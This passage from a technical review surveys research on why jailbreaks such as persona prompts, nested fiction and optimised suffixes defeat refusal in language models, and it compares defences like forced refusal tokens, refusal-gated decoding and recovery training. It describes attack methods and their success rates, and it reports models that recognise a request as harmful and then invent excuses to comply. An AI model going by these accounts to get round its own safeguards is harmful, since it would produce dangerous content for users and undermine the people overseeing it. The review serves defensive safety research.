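It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. People label these directions by looking at the texts that activate them most. LOCA then works in five steps:

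1. It gives every token of the jailbreak a partner in the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ. The template tokens after the user's message match one to one.
2. It measures the KL divergence between the two prompts' first-token probabilities.
3. For every token and direction in one layer, it uses the gradient to predict how much the divergence would fall if the jailbreak's hidden state took its partner's value along that direction.
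4. It makes the change with the best prediction.
5. It recalculates the gradients and repeats, up to 20 times in the main tests. Refusal counts as restored when the most likely first token matches that of the original refusal.

This took six to eight changes on average in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and about nine from layer 36 onwards in Gemma-3-27B. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison often failed even after 20 changes.

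Much of the advantage came from treating each token separately and recalculating after every change. In Gemma-2-2B, a version that ranked all the changes once at the start performed worse than the full method, as did one that also averaged the gradients over tokens. The value of a change therefore depends on which changes have already been made.

In Llama's early layers, LOCA's changes were mostly at tokens in the user's message. In the middle layers, they shifted towards the template tokens after the message and towards punctuation. This fits the earlier evidence that the refusal signal forms near the start of the answer.

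One case study examined an AutoDAN prompt that combined a "Developer Mode" persona with a request about illegal weapons. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal opening. The first, at the template token "assistant", strengthened a direction that is normally active after harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a direction associated with requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the persona had suppressed a refusal signal and made the request resemble harmless programming.

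The explanation of the same prompt in layer 3 is much less clear. It needed five changes. The first weakened a direction with no recognisable pattern. The last strengthened a direction usually active on harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely if the label is right. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misinterpreted this direction.

A successful search shows that its changes are sufficient to restore the refusal opening, but they may not be the fewest possible, because LOCA picks the best single change at each step without examining every combination. Pairing the tokens of the two messages at random worked about as well as the original matching. This makes the explanations harder to interpret, because it may matter little which word of the plain request supplies the replacement value.

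LOCA also depends on the first token. In 10% of eligible Llama cases, the refusal and the jailbroken answer began with the same word, which left LOCA little to correct. One jailbreak, for example, asked for an answer starting with the Roman numeral I, which matched the "I" of "I cannot". When a judge evaluated the complete answers in a sample of 50 Llama cases, LOCA still prevented more jailbreaks than the other two methods.

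### Whether an agreeable opening is the whole cause

If a jailbreak worked only by producing an agreeable first token, supplying that token directly would make its other effects unnecessary. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this on suffixes optimised with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They used attention knockout, which stops one group of tokens from attending to another in every layer without changing the prompt.

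One experiment took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. Almost every jailbreak failed when the blocked group was the template tokens just before the answer. Blocking the other connections only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

The knockout also stopped the model from opening with a word such as "Sure", so the simple explanation could account for this result. The team therefore prefilled an agreeable opening and blocked the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed, so the suffix must do something at the template tokens besides producing the opening. In the earlier arithmetic, it lowers r, the chance of a refusal opening, and also raises u₂, the chance of an unsafe answer after any other opening.

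A test in the opposite direction used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made the failed attack succeed in most cases. Also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens helped slightly more, and including later tokens added little. Much of the cause therefore lies near the start of the answer, which is consistent with shallow alignment, but the first word accounts for only part of it.

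Role-play may work differently from the optimised suffixes, which had more than 1.5 times as much influence on the attention output at the last template token as other added texts, including a handwritten jailbreak instruction. A wrapper written in ordinary sentences may need to rely less on overwhelming the request and more on changing how the model interprets it. Repeating the knockout and prefilling test with the persona, scenario and closing instructions would show whether the same conclusion holds for them.

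### Why the methods can disagree

The two studies found important heads in different layers, but they also searched different layers. Yin and colleagues found most compromised heads in layers 0–3, having examined only layers 0–12 in Llama-3 and 0–14 in Llama-2. Chowdhury and colleagues selected heads in layers 12 and 15, having examined only layers 10–15, 27 and 28. Neither team could have found all of the other's heads. The teams also studied different models and attacks, and made different edits. Subtracting a refusal direction can push a head's output further than any real prompt would, while copying an output from another run keeps it within the model's normal range.

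Interactions between segments cause another kind of disagreement. In the wrapper with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, deleting the scenario lowers the rate of harmful answers by 39.4 points, and deleting the instructions lowers it by 46.5. These drops add up to 85.9 points, but the two parts together raised the rate by only 51.9. Each deletion also removes the extra effect of combining the parts, so adding the drops counts that effect twice, and they can't be treated as each part's share of responsibility.

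Backup components can hide a cause completely. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two heads sends a refusal signal. Silencing one head changes nothing because the other still works, so testing heads one at a time would make both seem unimportant. But if a wrapper has silenced both, restoring either one brings refusal back. This would explain why the replacements in Llama-3.1-8B had large effects when they undid a wrapper's influence and much smaller ones when they introduced it. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test for backups, so other explanations remain possible.

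An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next. The link between "Developer Mode" and programming could be specific to that wording, and even for that prompt LOCA selected different directions in two layers. Averages, on the other hand, can hide differences between requests. The 56.2-point reduction from replacing three heads is an average over 258 requests in one wrapper, and those heads may determine the outcome for some requests and have no effect on others.

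## Studies of reasoning models: when the outcome is settled

Unlike an ordinary chat model, a reasoning model can use a reasoning trace before it answers to restate a request without the story around it and consider how the answer would be used. This helps only if the model could still either refuse or comply when the trace begins. Chowdhury and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen3-14B barely reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts. Other researchers have studied how early they can predict a refusal and how late they can still change the outcome.

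### Predicting refusal from the first reasoning token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak and 500 from a set of adversarial prompts written by experts. Most were wrapped requests. The study also used 6,750 harmless prompts, most from collections designed to provoke over-refusal.

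A linear probe used the last-layer hidden state at the first token of each trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. On prompts outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.84–0.95 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 76–88%. A second classifier used only the text of the first token. Its AUROC was 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B and about 0.5, or chance, for the other three models.

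Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 positions in the prompt to find out where the signal forms. Predictions were weak through most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. Some improvement there is expected, because the model hasn't processed the whole request until the end.

The comparison with the first token's text shows that the opening word doesn't reveal the outcome, but the probe could still be relying on simple features of the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 23.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 44.9% of the expert-written ones, so a probe that only recognised which collection a prompt came from would beat chance. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the prompt's text would show how much the hidden state adds.

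The outcome may also be hard to change at the point where it can be read. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed the end-of-prompt refusal direction from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models above, and reversed only 4% of its refusals. Removing a direction taken from the last token of the reasoning trace reversed none.

### Sampling answers from partial traces

Ri and colleagues then tested how much of the trace the model needs before its answers agree:

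1. They generated eight traces for each prompt.
2. They cut each trace after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
3. From each cut trace they generated eight final answers and calculated q, the share that were refusals.
4. They calculated 4q(1 − q) and averaged it over the traces.

They call the result continuation variance. It is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 4 × 1/8 × 7/8, or 0.44. If every answer were a coin toss, the expected value would be 0.875, because eight tosses often don't split evenly. In all four models, the measured value was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, and it fell further as the traces got longer. A value of 0.2 would result if the answers split evenly for one cut trace in five and were unanimous for the rest.

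Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning, and that later reasoning mostly continues what the opening began. Continuation variance alone can't establish this, because it only measures how much answers from the same cut differ from one another. If a trace led to eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight harmful answers when complete, the variance would be zero at both points even though the outcome had changed.

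Their comparison of answers with and without reasoning fills part of this gap. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where it differed, reasoning generally didn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 comply more with both kinds, and it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. Forcing the models to reason past the point where they would normally stop changed little.

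The traces can still look like deliberation. Three leading language models labelled each sentence in traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. For each switch, Ri and colleagues cut the trace just before and just after it, and generated 100 answers from each version. Depending on the model, 71–92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three quarters of switches happened when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. For example, a trace might raise a safety concern and then dismiss it while nearly every answer sampled along the way was harmful. When a switch had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so written deliberation can influence these models, though it seldom does.

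### The refusal drop at the first generated token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a weakness at the same token. They compared each of three distilled models with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The distilled models are smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning traces from its large model R1.

Yang and colleagues identified attention heads that support refusal in the chat model, then used the effect of disabling them to calculate a refusal direction for each layer. They measured refusal strength at a token by how far the hidden state extends along each layer's direction, averaged over all layers. The directions also worked in the distilled models. Adding them to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%.

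While reading plain harmful requests, the distilled models had refusal strengths fairly similar to those of the chat models. At the first generated token, the chat models' strengths stayed high and the distilled models' strengths dropped. Yang and colleagues measured how much the gap between the two models grew from the last prompt token to the first generated one, then divided that by the average size of the four strengths (two models at two tokens). Suppose the chat model has a strength of 2.0 at both tokens and the distilled model goes from 1.6 to 0.4. The gap grows by 1.2, from 0.4 to 1.6, and the average size is (2.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 0.4)/4 = 1.5, so the result is 1.2/1.5 = 80%. Yang and colleagues found 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

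Nearly all the distilled models' traces began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. Similar habits in other models would explain why Ri and colleagues could predict so little from the first token's text. When Yang and colleagues forced the trace to begin with the token "Safety" instead, the rate of harmful answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen model. Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better. Adding the refusal directions at only the first generated token gave rates of 7.4% for Llama and 15.0% for Qwen.

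These interventions are good evidence that the start of the trace affects the outcome, but weaker evidence that the drop in refusal strength explains why these models are unsafe. The smaller Qwen model had by far the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than the Llama model. The Llama model's refusal strength also dropped on harmless requests.

Forcing "Safety" both removes the agreeable "Okay" and introduces the subject of safety. A neutral opening would separate these effects. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that inserted phrases without explicit safety language, such as "Wait, think again", left the reasoning below its safety threshold, which suggests that mentioning safety makes a difference.

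### A trained safety token and its limits

The best opening is probably not an ordinary word, so Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token called SafeToken. It is a single vector, 4,096 numbers long in the Llama model, that the software inserts at the start of the trace. They trained it on 1,000 examples and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the results without and with the token, in percent.

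| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreak prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 37.3 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 23.2 | 5.2 → 11.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 49.2 → 4.8 | 52.7 → 24.9 | 13.2 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 → 0.0 | 39.8 → 16.4 | 1.6 → 11.2 |

The effect depended on the token's position. With a token trained for the front of the user's prompt instead, the two distilled models answered 41.9% and 64.9% of the plain harmful requests, more than with no token.

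The token removed at least nine tenths of the harmful answers to plain requests but only slightly more than half of those to WildJailbreak prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful, which would leave little awareness of risk for the token to turn into a refusal. This explanation is plausible for disguised requests but fits readable role-play less well, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that the harm signal at the request stayed strong there. Measuring that signal on the prompts where the token failed would test the explanation. The over-refusal figures also suggest that part of the gain, especially in the distilled Qwen model, comes from general caution.

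### Where refusal fails

Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is predictable at the first reasoning token, while Yang and colleagues found that refusal collapses there. Both can be true because Ri and colleagues compared prompts within one model, while Yang and colleagues compared two models on the same prompts. Suppose two prompts have refusal strengths of 2 and 1 when the model finishes reading them, and 0.8 and 0.2 at the first generated token. The average has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5, but the first prompt still ranks above the second, so a probe can still tell which one the model is more likely to refuse.

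The two studies also used different models, layers and kinds of prompt. Both included the distilled Llama model, but Ri and colleagues report only how well its refusals and compliant cases separate at each point of the trace. The two groups separate well at the first token, less well in the middle and well again at the end.

A probe predicts what a model will do if it begins its trace as usual. Forcing a different first word can still change what the model does, so the outcome is likely but not settled before the trace begins.

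*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) also places the decision at the start of generation. The study translated a medical model's internal states into words and found similar safety concerns for the 14 unsafe requests the model refused and the 6 it answered. Refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases while the model was reading the prompt, but in all 14 once it began to generate. Ri and colleagues, however, could predict the outcome from the end of the prompt. The medical study could easily have missed such an early signal, because it had only 20 cases and its method detects only what it can verbalise.

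*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) locates the failure of poorly aligned models at the other end of the reasoning trace, where the probe's refusal score drops just before the answer, as described earlier. The score dropped little or not at all in Phi-4 and the reasoning version of Qwen3. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

This is hard to reconcile with a collapse at the first token, because both studies include the same distilled Llama and Qwen models. The way the later drop was measured may explain part of the conflict. The probe was trained to separate refusals of harmful requests from answers in ordinary conversations, so it could be responding to a harmful topic as well as to a coming refusal. A high score in the middle of the trace might then mean only that the model was still writing about something harmful. The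 drop does seem to matter, though, because disabling a few attention heads that lowered the score brought attack success below 10%.

### Models that argue themselves into complying

The content of some reasoning traces strongly appears to affect the outcome, which would mean that the outcome is not always settled at the start. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code often invent an excuse for a harmful request. A model may in effect supply its own professional pretext or fictional scenario by assuming that the user is a security professional or is writing a story, although nothing in the prompt indicates this.

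On 313 plain harmful requests, attack success was below 5% for the original models and 60–95% for the versions trained to reason. In 20–60% of the successes, the trace contained at least one such excuse. Over 85% of the traces with excuses also described the request as harmful or illegal, so ignorance of the harm can't explain many of these cases. When asked directly, the models classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe.

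To test whether the excuses have an effect, Yong and Bach stopped one model after each excuse and regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained one, keeping everything before it the same. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the hidden state's score along a compliance direction by 3.1 on average and lowered its score along a perceived-harm direction by 2.9. The replacements changed neither score by more than 0.2.

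This comparison shows that the excuses change the model's internal state, but it doesn't measure whether they change the final answer. In a separate test, pushing the state back towards perceived harm after an excuse produced more refusals, so the direction does influence the answer. An excuse may still be too weak to decide it. After Yong and Bach added safety examples to the training, about 37% of the traces that ended in a safe answer still contained excuses.

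Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, looked for the same pattern on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and included the full DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the distilled models. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the model had recognised the risk in its reasoning and then overridden it. In more than half of these cases, the model decided that adding a warning was enough. In another 37–41%, it reinterpreted the request as harmless. These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's partly because Mao and colleagues count the decision to add a warning, which need not involve an invented excuse.

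Neither study shows how often the excuse came first and how often the model was already going to comply. Someone could find out by applying the resampling test of Ri and colleagues to excuses, generating many answers from just before and just after each one. Their results for switches of stance suggest that many excuses would have no effect.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, give another reason not to take the text at face value. They trained probes on hidden states from the trace to predict whether the answer would be safe, and compared them with people and language models that read the trace's text. On StrongREJECT, the probe for one 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 69, while GPT-4.1-nano and text classifiers scored at most 52. From the first 20 sentences, a probe could predict the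 safety of answers generated up to 50 sentences later. For the distilled Llama model, however, a text classifier did better than the probe on a second measure.

### Changing the trace and the hidden state separately

The clearest evidence that the trace has its own influence comes from *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the first-token study. The team took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model refused and steered the model's hidden states away from refusal while controlling which trace it used.

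| Trace | Steering | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0 |
| Original | Yes | 39 |
| None | Yes | 70 |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94 |
| Written under steering | No | 48 |

Steering worked on 39% of the requests with the original trace in place, and on 70% with no trace. A trace that argues for refusal therefore makes the model harder to push towards compliance. In the last row, the model ran without steering but received a trace written under steering, and it answered almost half of the requests it had previously refused.

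These results fit an account in which the outcome forms early: the model's state at the start influences what it writes, and the written trace then helps to sustain that outcome. The figures come from the most effective layers in a single model. The 100 requests refused here come from JailbreakBench, on which *First Token Matters* reports a 45% attack success rate for the same model, so the two teams' settings or judges must have differed considerably.

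Reasoning models settle only some kinds of decision early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering that early decision reversed the behaviour in 7–79% of cases, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied when a model should act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the trace, it could predict the decision no better than from the text alone, with an AUROC of 0.64–0.68. The AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end. Ri and colleagues also cite studies of ordinary questions, where answers to easy questions were readable from the start but answers to hard ones were much less so. By analogy, a wrapper that takes several steps to see through might leave the outcome open for longer than a plain request.

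### Tests on larger and newer models

Outside researchers can't access the hidden states of the leading closed models, so tests on these models mostly compare answers with more and less reasoning. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) made this comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models. Turning on reasoning changed how often they refused by at most 1.5 percentage points. In Qwen3-32B, it changed the wording more than the outcome, with refusals without any explanation falling from 18.3% to 8.9% and ethical explanations becoming more common. Reasoning could still have changed the outcome on individual prompts, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the total.

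Some evidence suggests that more reasoning helps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Zaremba and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1 models became more robust in a few settings when given more computing time. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra against prompt injection, which places hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. First attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort. This gain was small, and prompt injection is a different problem from refusing a user's harmful request.

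In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested detected hostile prompts less accurately with light reasoning than without it, though a larger reasoning budget might have given a different result.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) compared models of different sizes and at different levels of reasoning effort under an automated attack. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of HarmBench requests for GPT-OSS-20B and 87.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times larger. For GPT-5, success rose from 14.0% with minimal reasoning to 23.0% with low reasoning. It fell to zero at medium effort, but OpenAI's system rejected most of those requests before the model produced any output.

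## Trials of defences that act on the start of the answer

If refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, developers can try to protect those tokens. Some methods act while the model generates its answer and leave its weights unchanged. Others train the model further so that it refuses more reliably or recovers after it starts to comply. Trials need to measure over-refusal, answer quality and the computation required, as well as attack success. For role-play, they should also check whether the model can still play a villain in a harmless story, but few trials do this.

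### Forcing the first token of a refusal

Refusals begin so uniformly that a single token can stand for most of them. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* turns this into a defence:

1. The developer gives the model 36 harmful requests and collects two refusals of each, which GPT-4 checks.
2. The developer counts how often each first token occurs in these 72 refusals.
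3. For every new prompt, harmful or not, the software draws the first token of the answer from those frequencies.
4. The model continues the answer as usual.

In practice this nearly always forces the answer to begin with "I". All the refusals collected from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 began that way. Because "I" can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer, the model can still write either, and the method does not need to detect harm.

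The team tested eight attacks with 50 prompts each. Two of the attacks use wrappers like those discussed in earlier sections. DeepInception nests the request in layers of fiction, and ReNeLLM rewords it and places it inside a task such as completing code or a table. The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, without and with the defence.

| Model | DeepInception | ReNeLLM | AutoDAN | Optimised suffixes |
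|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 → 6 | 100 → 46 | 88 → 0 | 98 → 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 32 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 38 | 96 → 38 | 18 → 0 | 10 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86 → 18 | 78 → 40 | 66 → 20 | 0 → 0 |

The defence nearly eliminated the suffix attacks, but ReNeLLM still succeeded 38–46% of the time on three of the four models. This is probably because the suffixes are designed to produce an opening such as "Sure", which the forced token prevents, while ReNeLLM's readable tasks also affect what the model writes after the opening.

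These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which can miss harmful answers. Under AutoDAN, the defended Gemma model had a success rate of 20% but an average harm score of 2.34 on GPT-4's scale from 1 to 5. If only 20% of the answers had been harmful, the average would have been at most 1.8.

The choice of token affects how well the defence works. An automated rewriting attack called PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 88% of the time with no defence, 46% when the team forced the answer to begin with the neutral word "Hi", and 6% when they forced it to begin with the refusal token.

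The defence added about 2% to Llama-2's response time and barely changed the quality of its general answers. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose by one or two percentage points in three models and from 12.0% to 20.8% in Gemma. Coding performance fell more than general answer quality, with Qwen's score on a programming benchmark dropping from 72.0% to 63.4% even after the team stripped out the forced opening. Compared with no defence, forcing one refusal token lowered the quality of Llama-2's general answers by about 1.5%, forcing two lowered it by about 11%, and forcing four lowered it by about 24%.

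### Checking the most likely opening before sampling

A model whose most likely answer is a refusal may still comply when the software samples from less likely tokens. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, designed a check for this case:

1. The model starts an answer greedily, which means that the software always picks the most likely token.
2. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of refusal openings for that model.
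3. If the text no longer matches any of them, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text still matches, the model finishes the greedy answer and the user receives that refusal.

The trial covered seven models and 2,650 prompts, 2,000 of them from WildJailbreak. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding on average, and the check raised this to 98.3%. The difference is larger for a user who tries repeatedly. With ordinary sampling, 14.5–38.2% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts, compared with 1.5–11.9% with the check.

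For prompts the models answered, the check added 2.2–4.3% to the typical response time. A variant that first predicts refusal from the hidden state at the last prompt token added at most 0.5%.

This method protects only refusals that the model would already give under greedy decoding. If a role-play wrapper makes a harmful answer the most likely one, the check lets it through. Howard and colleagues state this limit. The check also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

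The list of openings is another weak point. Depending on the model, the check missed 2.5–20.3% of refusals produced by greedy decoding, mostly because they began with a deflection, an objection or unlisted wording. It could easily miss a refusal given in a character's voice too.

### Using "Sure" and "Sorry" as anchors

Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, try to detect harmful prompts before forcing a refusal. Their detector uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. These gradients describe how the weights would change if the model were trained to answer a given prompt with "Sure" or "Sorry".

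1. The developer calculates the gradients for ten harmful and ten harmless example prompts.
2. The developer keeps the parts of the model where harmful prompts have similar gradients to one another but not to those of harmless prompts.
3. For a new prompt, the software measures how closely its gradients in those parts match the harmful examples, once for "Sure" and once for "Sorry".
4. If both scores exceed their thresholds, the software starts the answer with "Sorry" or a short refusal, and the model continues from there.

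An earlier detector, GradSafe, used only "Sure". Adding "Sorry" as a second anchor did not clearly improve detection overall. On XSTest, false alarms fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, but the share of harmful prompts missed rose from 5.0% to 9.0%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, the share of harmful prompts missed fell from 33.6% to 27.3%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

Users would probably see more refusals than these figures show. Without any defence, the models refused 57.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the method can't prevent those refusals because it sends unflagged prompts to the same models. The 3.3% must therefore count only the detector's false alarms.

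The method added 13–18 milliseconds before the first token and needed extra memory to calculate gradients. Its harmful examples include a storytelling prompt and a persona prompt with two contrasting answers, but Chiniya and colleagues give no separate results for role-play or task wrappers. The method fixes only the first few tokens and the model writes the rest, although they describe the refusal as guaranteed.

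### Letting the model reassess its answer

A defence that acts only on the opening fails when the harmful content comes later in the answer. In the earlier arithmetic, forcing a refusal opening raises r to 1 but does not change u₁, the chance of an unsafe answer after that opening. If a wrapper asks for a short lecture on safety followed by the forbidden content, u₁ might be 0.3, and the forced refusal would then fail in 30% of cases.

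*Any-Depth Alignment* addresses this by repeating the check as the answer grows:

1. Every 25 to 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far.
2. It adds the assistant-start tokens to the copy, as if a new answer were about to begin.
3. The model writes up to 20 tokens in the copy.
4. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it deletes the copy and the answer continues.

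A faster version skips the trial text and instead uses a linear probe to read the hidden state at the inserted tokens. The software stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

Reassessment can work because the model has more evidence once it has begun to answer. At the start of the answer, hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped considerably. As the answers got longer, the two groups became easier to separate at the inserted tokens but harder to separate at ordinary answer tokens.

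The main tests prefilled the start of the model's answer with harmful text. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B on its own refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four benchmarks. It refused 79–94% with trial refusals and at least 99.7% with the probe. Claude Sonnet 4 on its own refused less than a quarter of requests after 100 harmful tokens. With trial refusals, it refused over 95% even after 500.

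The team also tested optimised suffixes and three automated attacks that write readable prompts, including AutoDAN and PAIR. On Gemma, the probe reduced the average success rate from over 50% to 2%. These results don't separate role-play from other readable prompts. The team also counted an attack as stopped if any check halted the answer, although the user may already have received some harmful text.

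The probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check, roughly the time the model takes to write one token. Trial refusals can take much longer, since a model that writes 20 trial tokens after every 25 real ones generates 80% more text. But the probe requires access to hidden states, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

### Training on recovery from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues tried to teach this kind of recovery through training. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training cases, the model learned to refuse immediately. In the other half, it saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to continue with the refusal. The training minimises

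α · mean[−log π(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + (1 − α) · mean[−log π(original answer | harmless request)],

where π is the model's probability, as before, and α is 0.2. The second part preserves the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
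| Optimised suffixes, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training adds no computation when the model is used, and the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues did not test role-play or task wrappers in these trials.

Later tests in *Any-Depth Alignment* suggest that the protection is narrow. A version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused only 47–61% of requests after 500 harmful tokens; training had used only 100. AutoDAN's readable prompts succeeded 94% of the time on this model and 92% on the original, so the training did not help against them. The wrapper may change how the model interprets the request, which would make the model less likely to switch to a refusal.

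The protection also wore off quickly. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The paper lists an over-refusal rate of 12.8% on XSTest for recovery training. This is lower than the original model's 14.0%, but the method section describes it as an increase.

### Strengthening the harm and refusal signals together

*HARC* trains the model's hidden states directly. Its measurements on Llama-3.1-8B suggest why different wrappers may need different defences. DAN prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as code to complete, suppressed both.

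The training measures how closely hidden states align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, as cosine similarities p_harm and p_ref. For harmful prompts, it adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is the minimum alignment the developer wants. Suppose m is 0.5 and a prompt gives a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1. The harmfulness signal is strong enough, so the whole penalty of 0.4 comes from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the training penalises any positive alignment with either direction.

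The training applies the same penalties to the average hidden state over the first 32 answer tokens, because harm may become recognisable only after the model starts writing. It also rewards written refusals and keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

The penalty strengthens the two signals separately and doesn't make one depend on the other. But the two directions became more similar in the trained layers and in the layers after them, which is better evidence for a link.

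The table gives results before and after training, in percent. PAP rewrites requests with persuasion techniques.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 47.0 → 6.0 | 74.8 → 14.0 |
| PAP success | 65.5 → 1.0 | 72.8 → 4.0 |
| DeepInception success | 24.5 → 1.0 | 63.7 → 1.0 |
| CodeAttack success | 35.0 → 29.0 | 41.7 → 34.0 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.9 → 3.5 | 9.1 → 2.6 |

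Nested fiction almost stopped working, but the code task remained effective. CodeAttack prompts produce little harmfulness signal for the training to strengthen. Adding preference training to *HARC* reduced CodeAttack's success to 6.0% on Llama but raised over-refusal on another benchmark from 8.1% to 19.5%. On Qwen, the combination performed worse overall than *HARC* alone.

Ordinary supervised training on the same prompts reduced the average success of the four attacks on Llama from 43.0% to 15.7%, while the new method, which trains the hidden states, reduced it to 9.2%. Supervised training also raised over-refusal on XSTest to 23.9% and made CodeAttack more successful. The advantage of training the hidden states is therefore largely that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. The new method adds no checks while the model is running, and general test scores barely changed. Someone with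 access to the weights could undo the protection with about 160 harmful training examples.

### Teaching characters to refuse

A standard refusal interrupts a role-play, so Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse in character, with a method they call MD-Shield. They took cases where the model had complied and used GPT-4 to write a better reasoning trace and answer. In the new trace, the character first feels an impulse to comply, then considers whether the request could cause harm outside the story, and then rejects the idea that staying in character requires compliance. A thief, for instance, might refuse out of professional pride.

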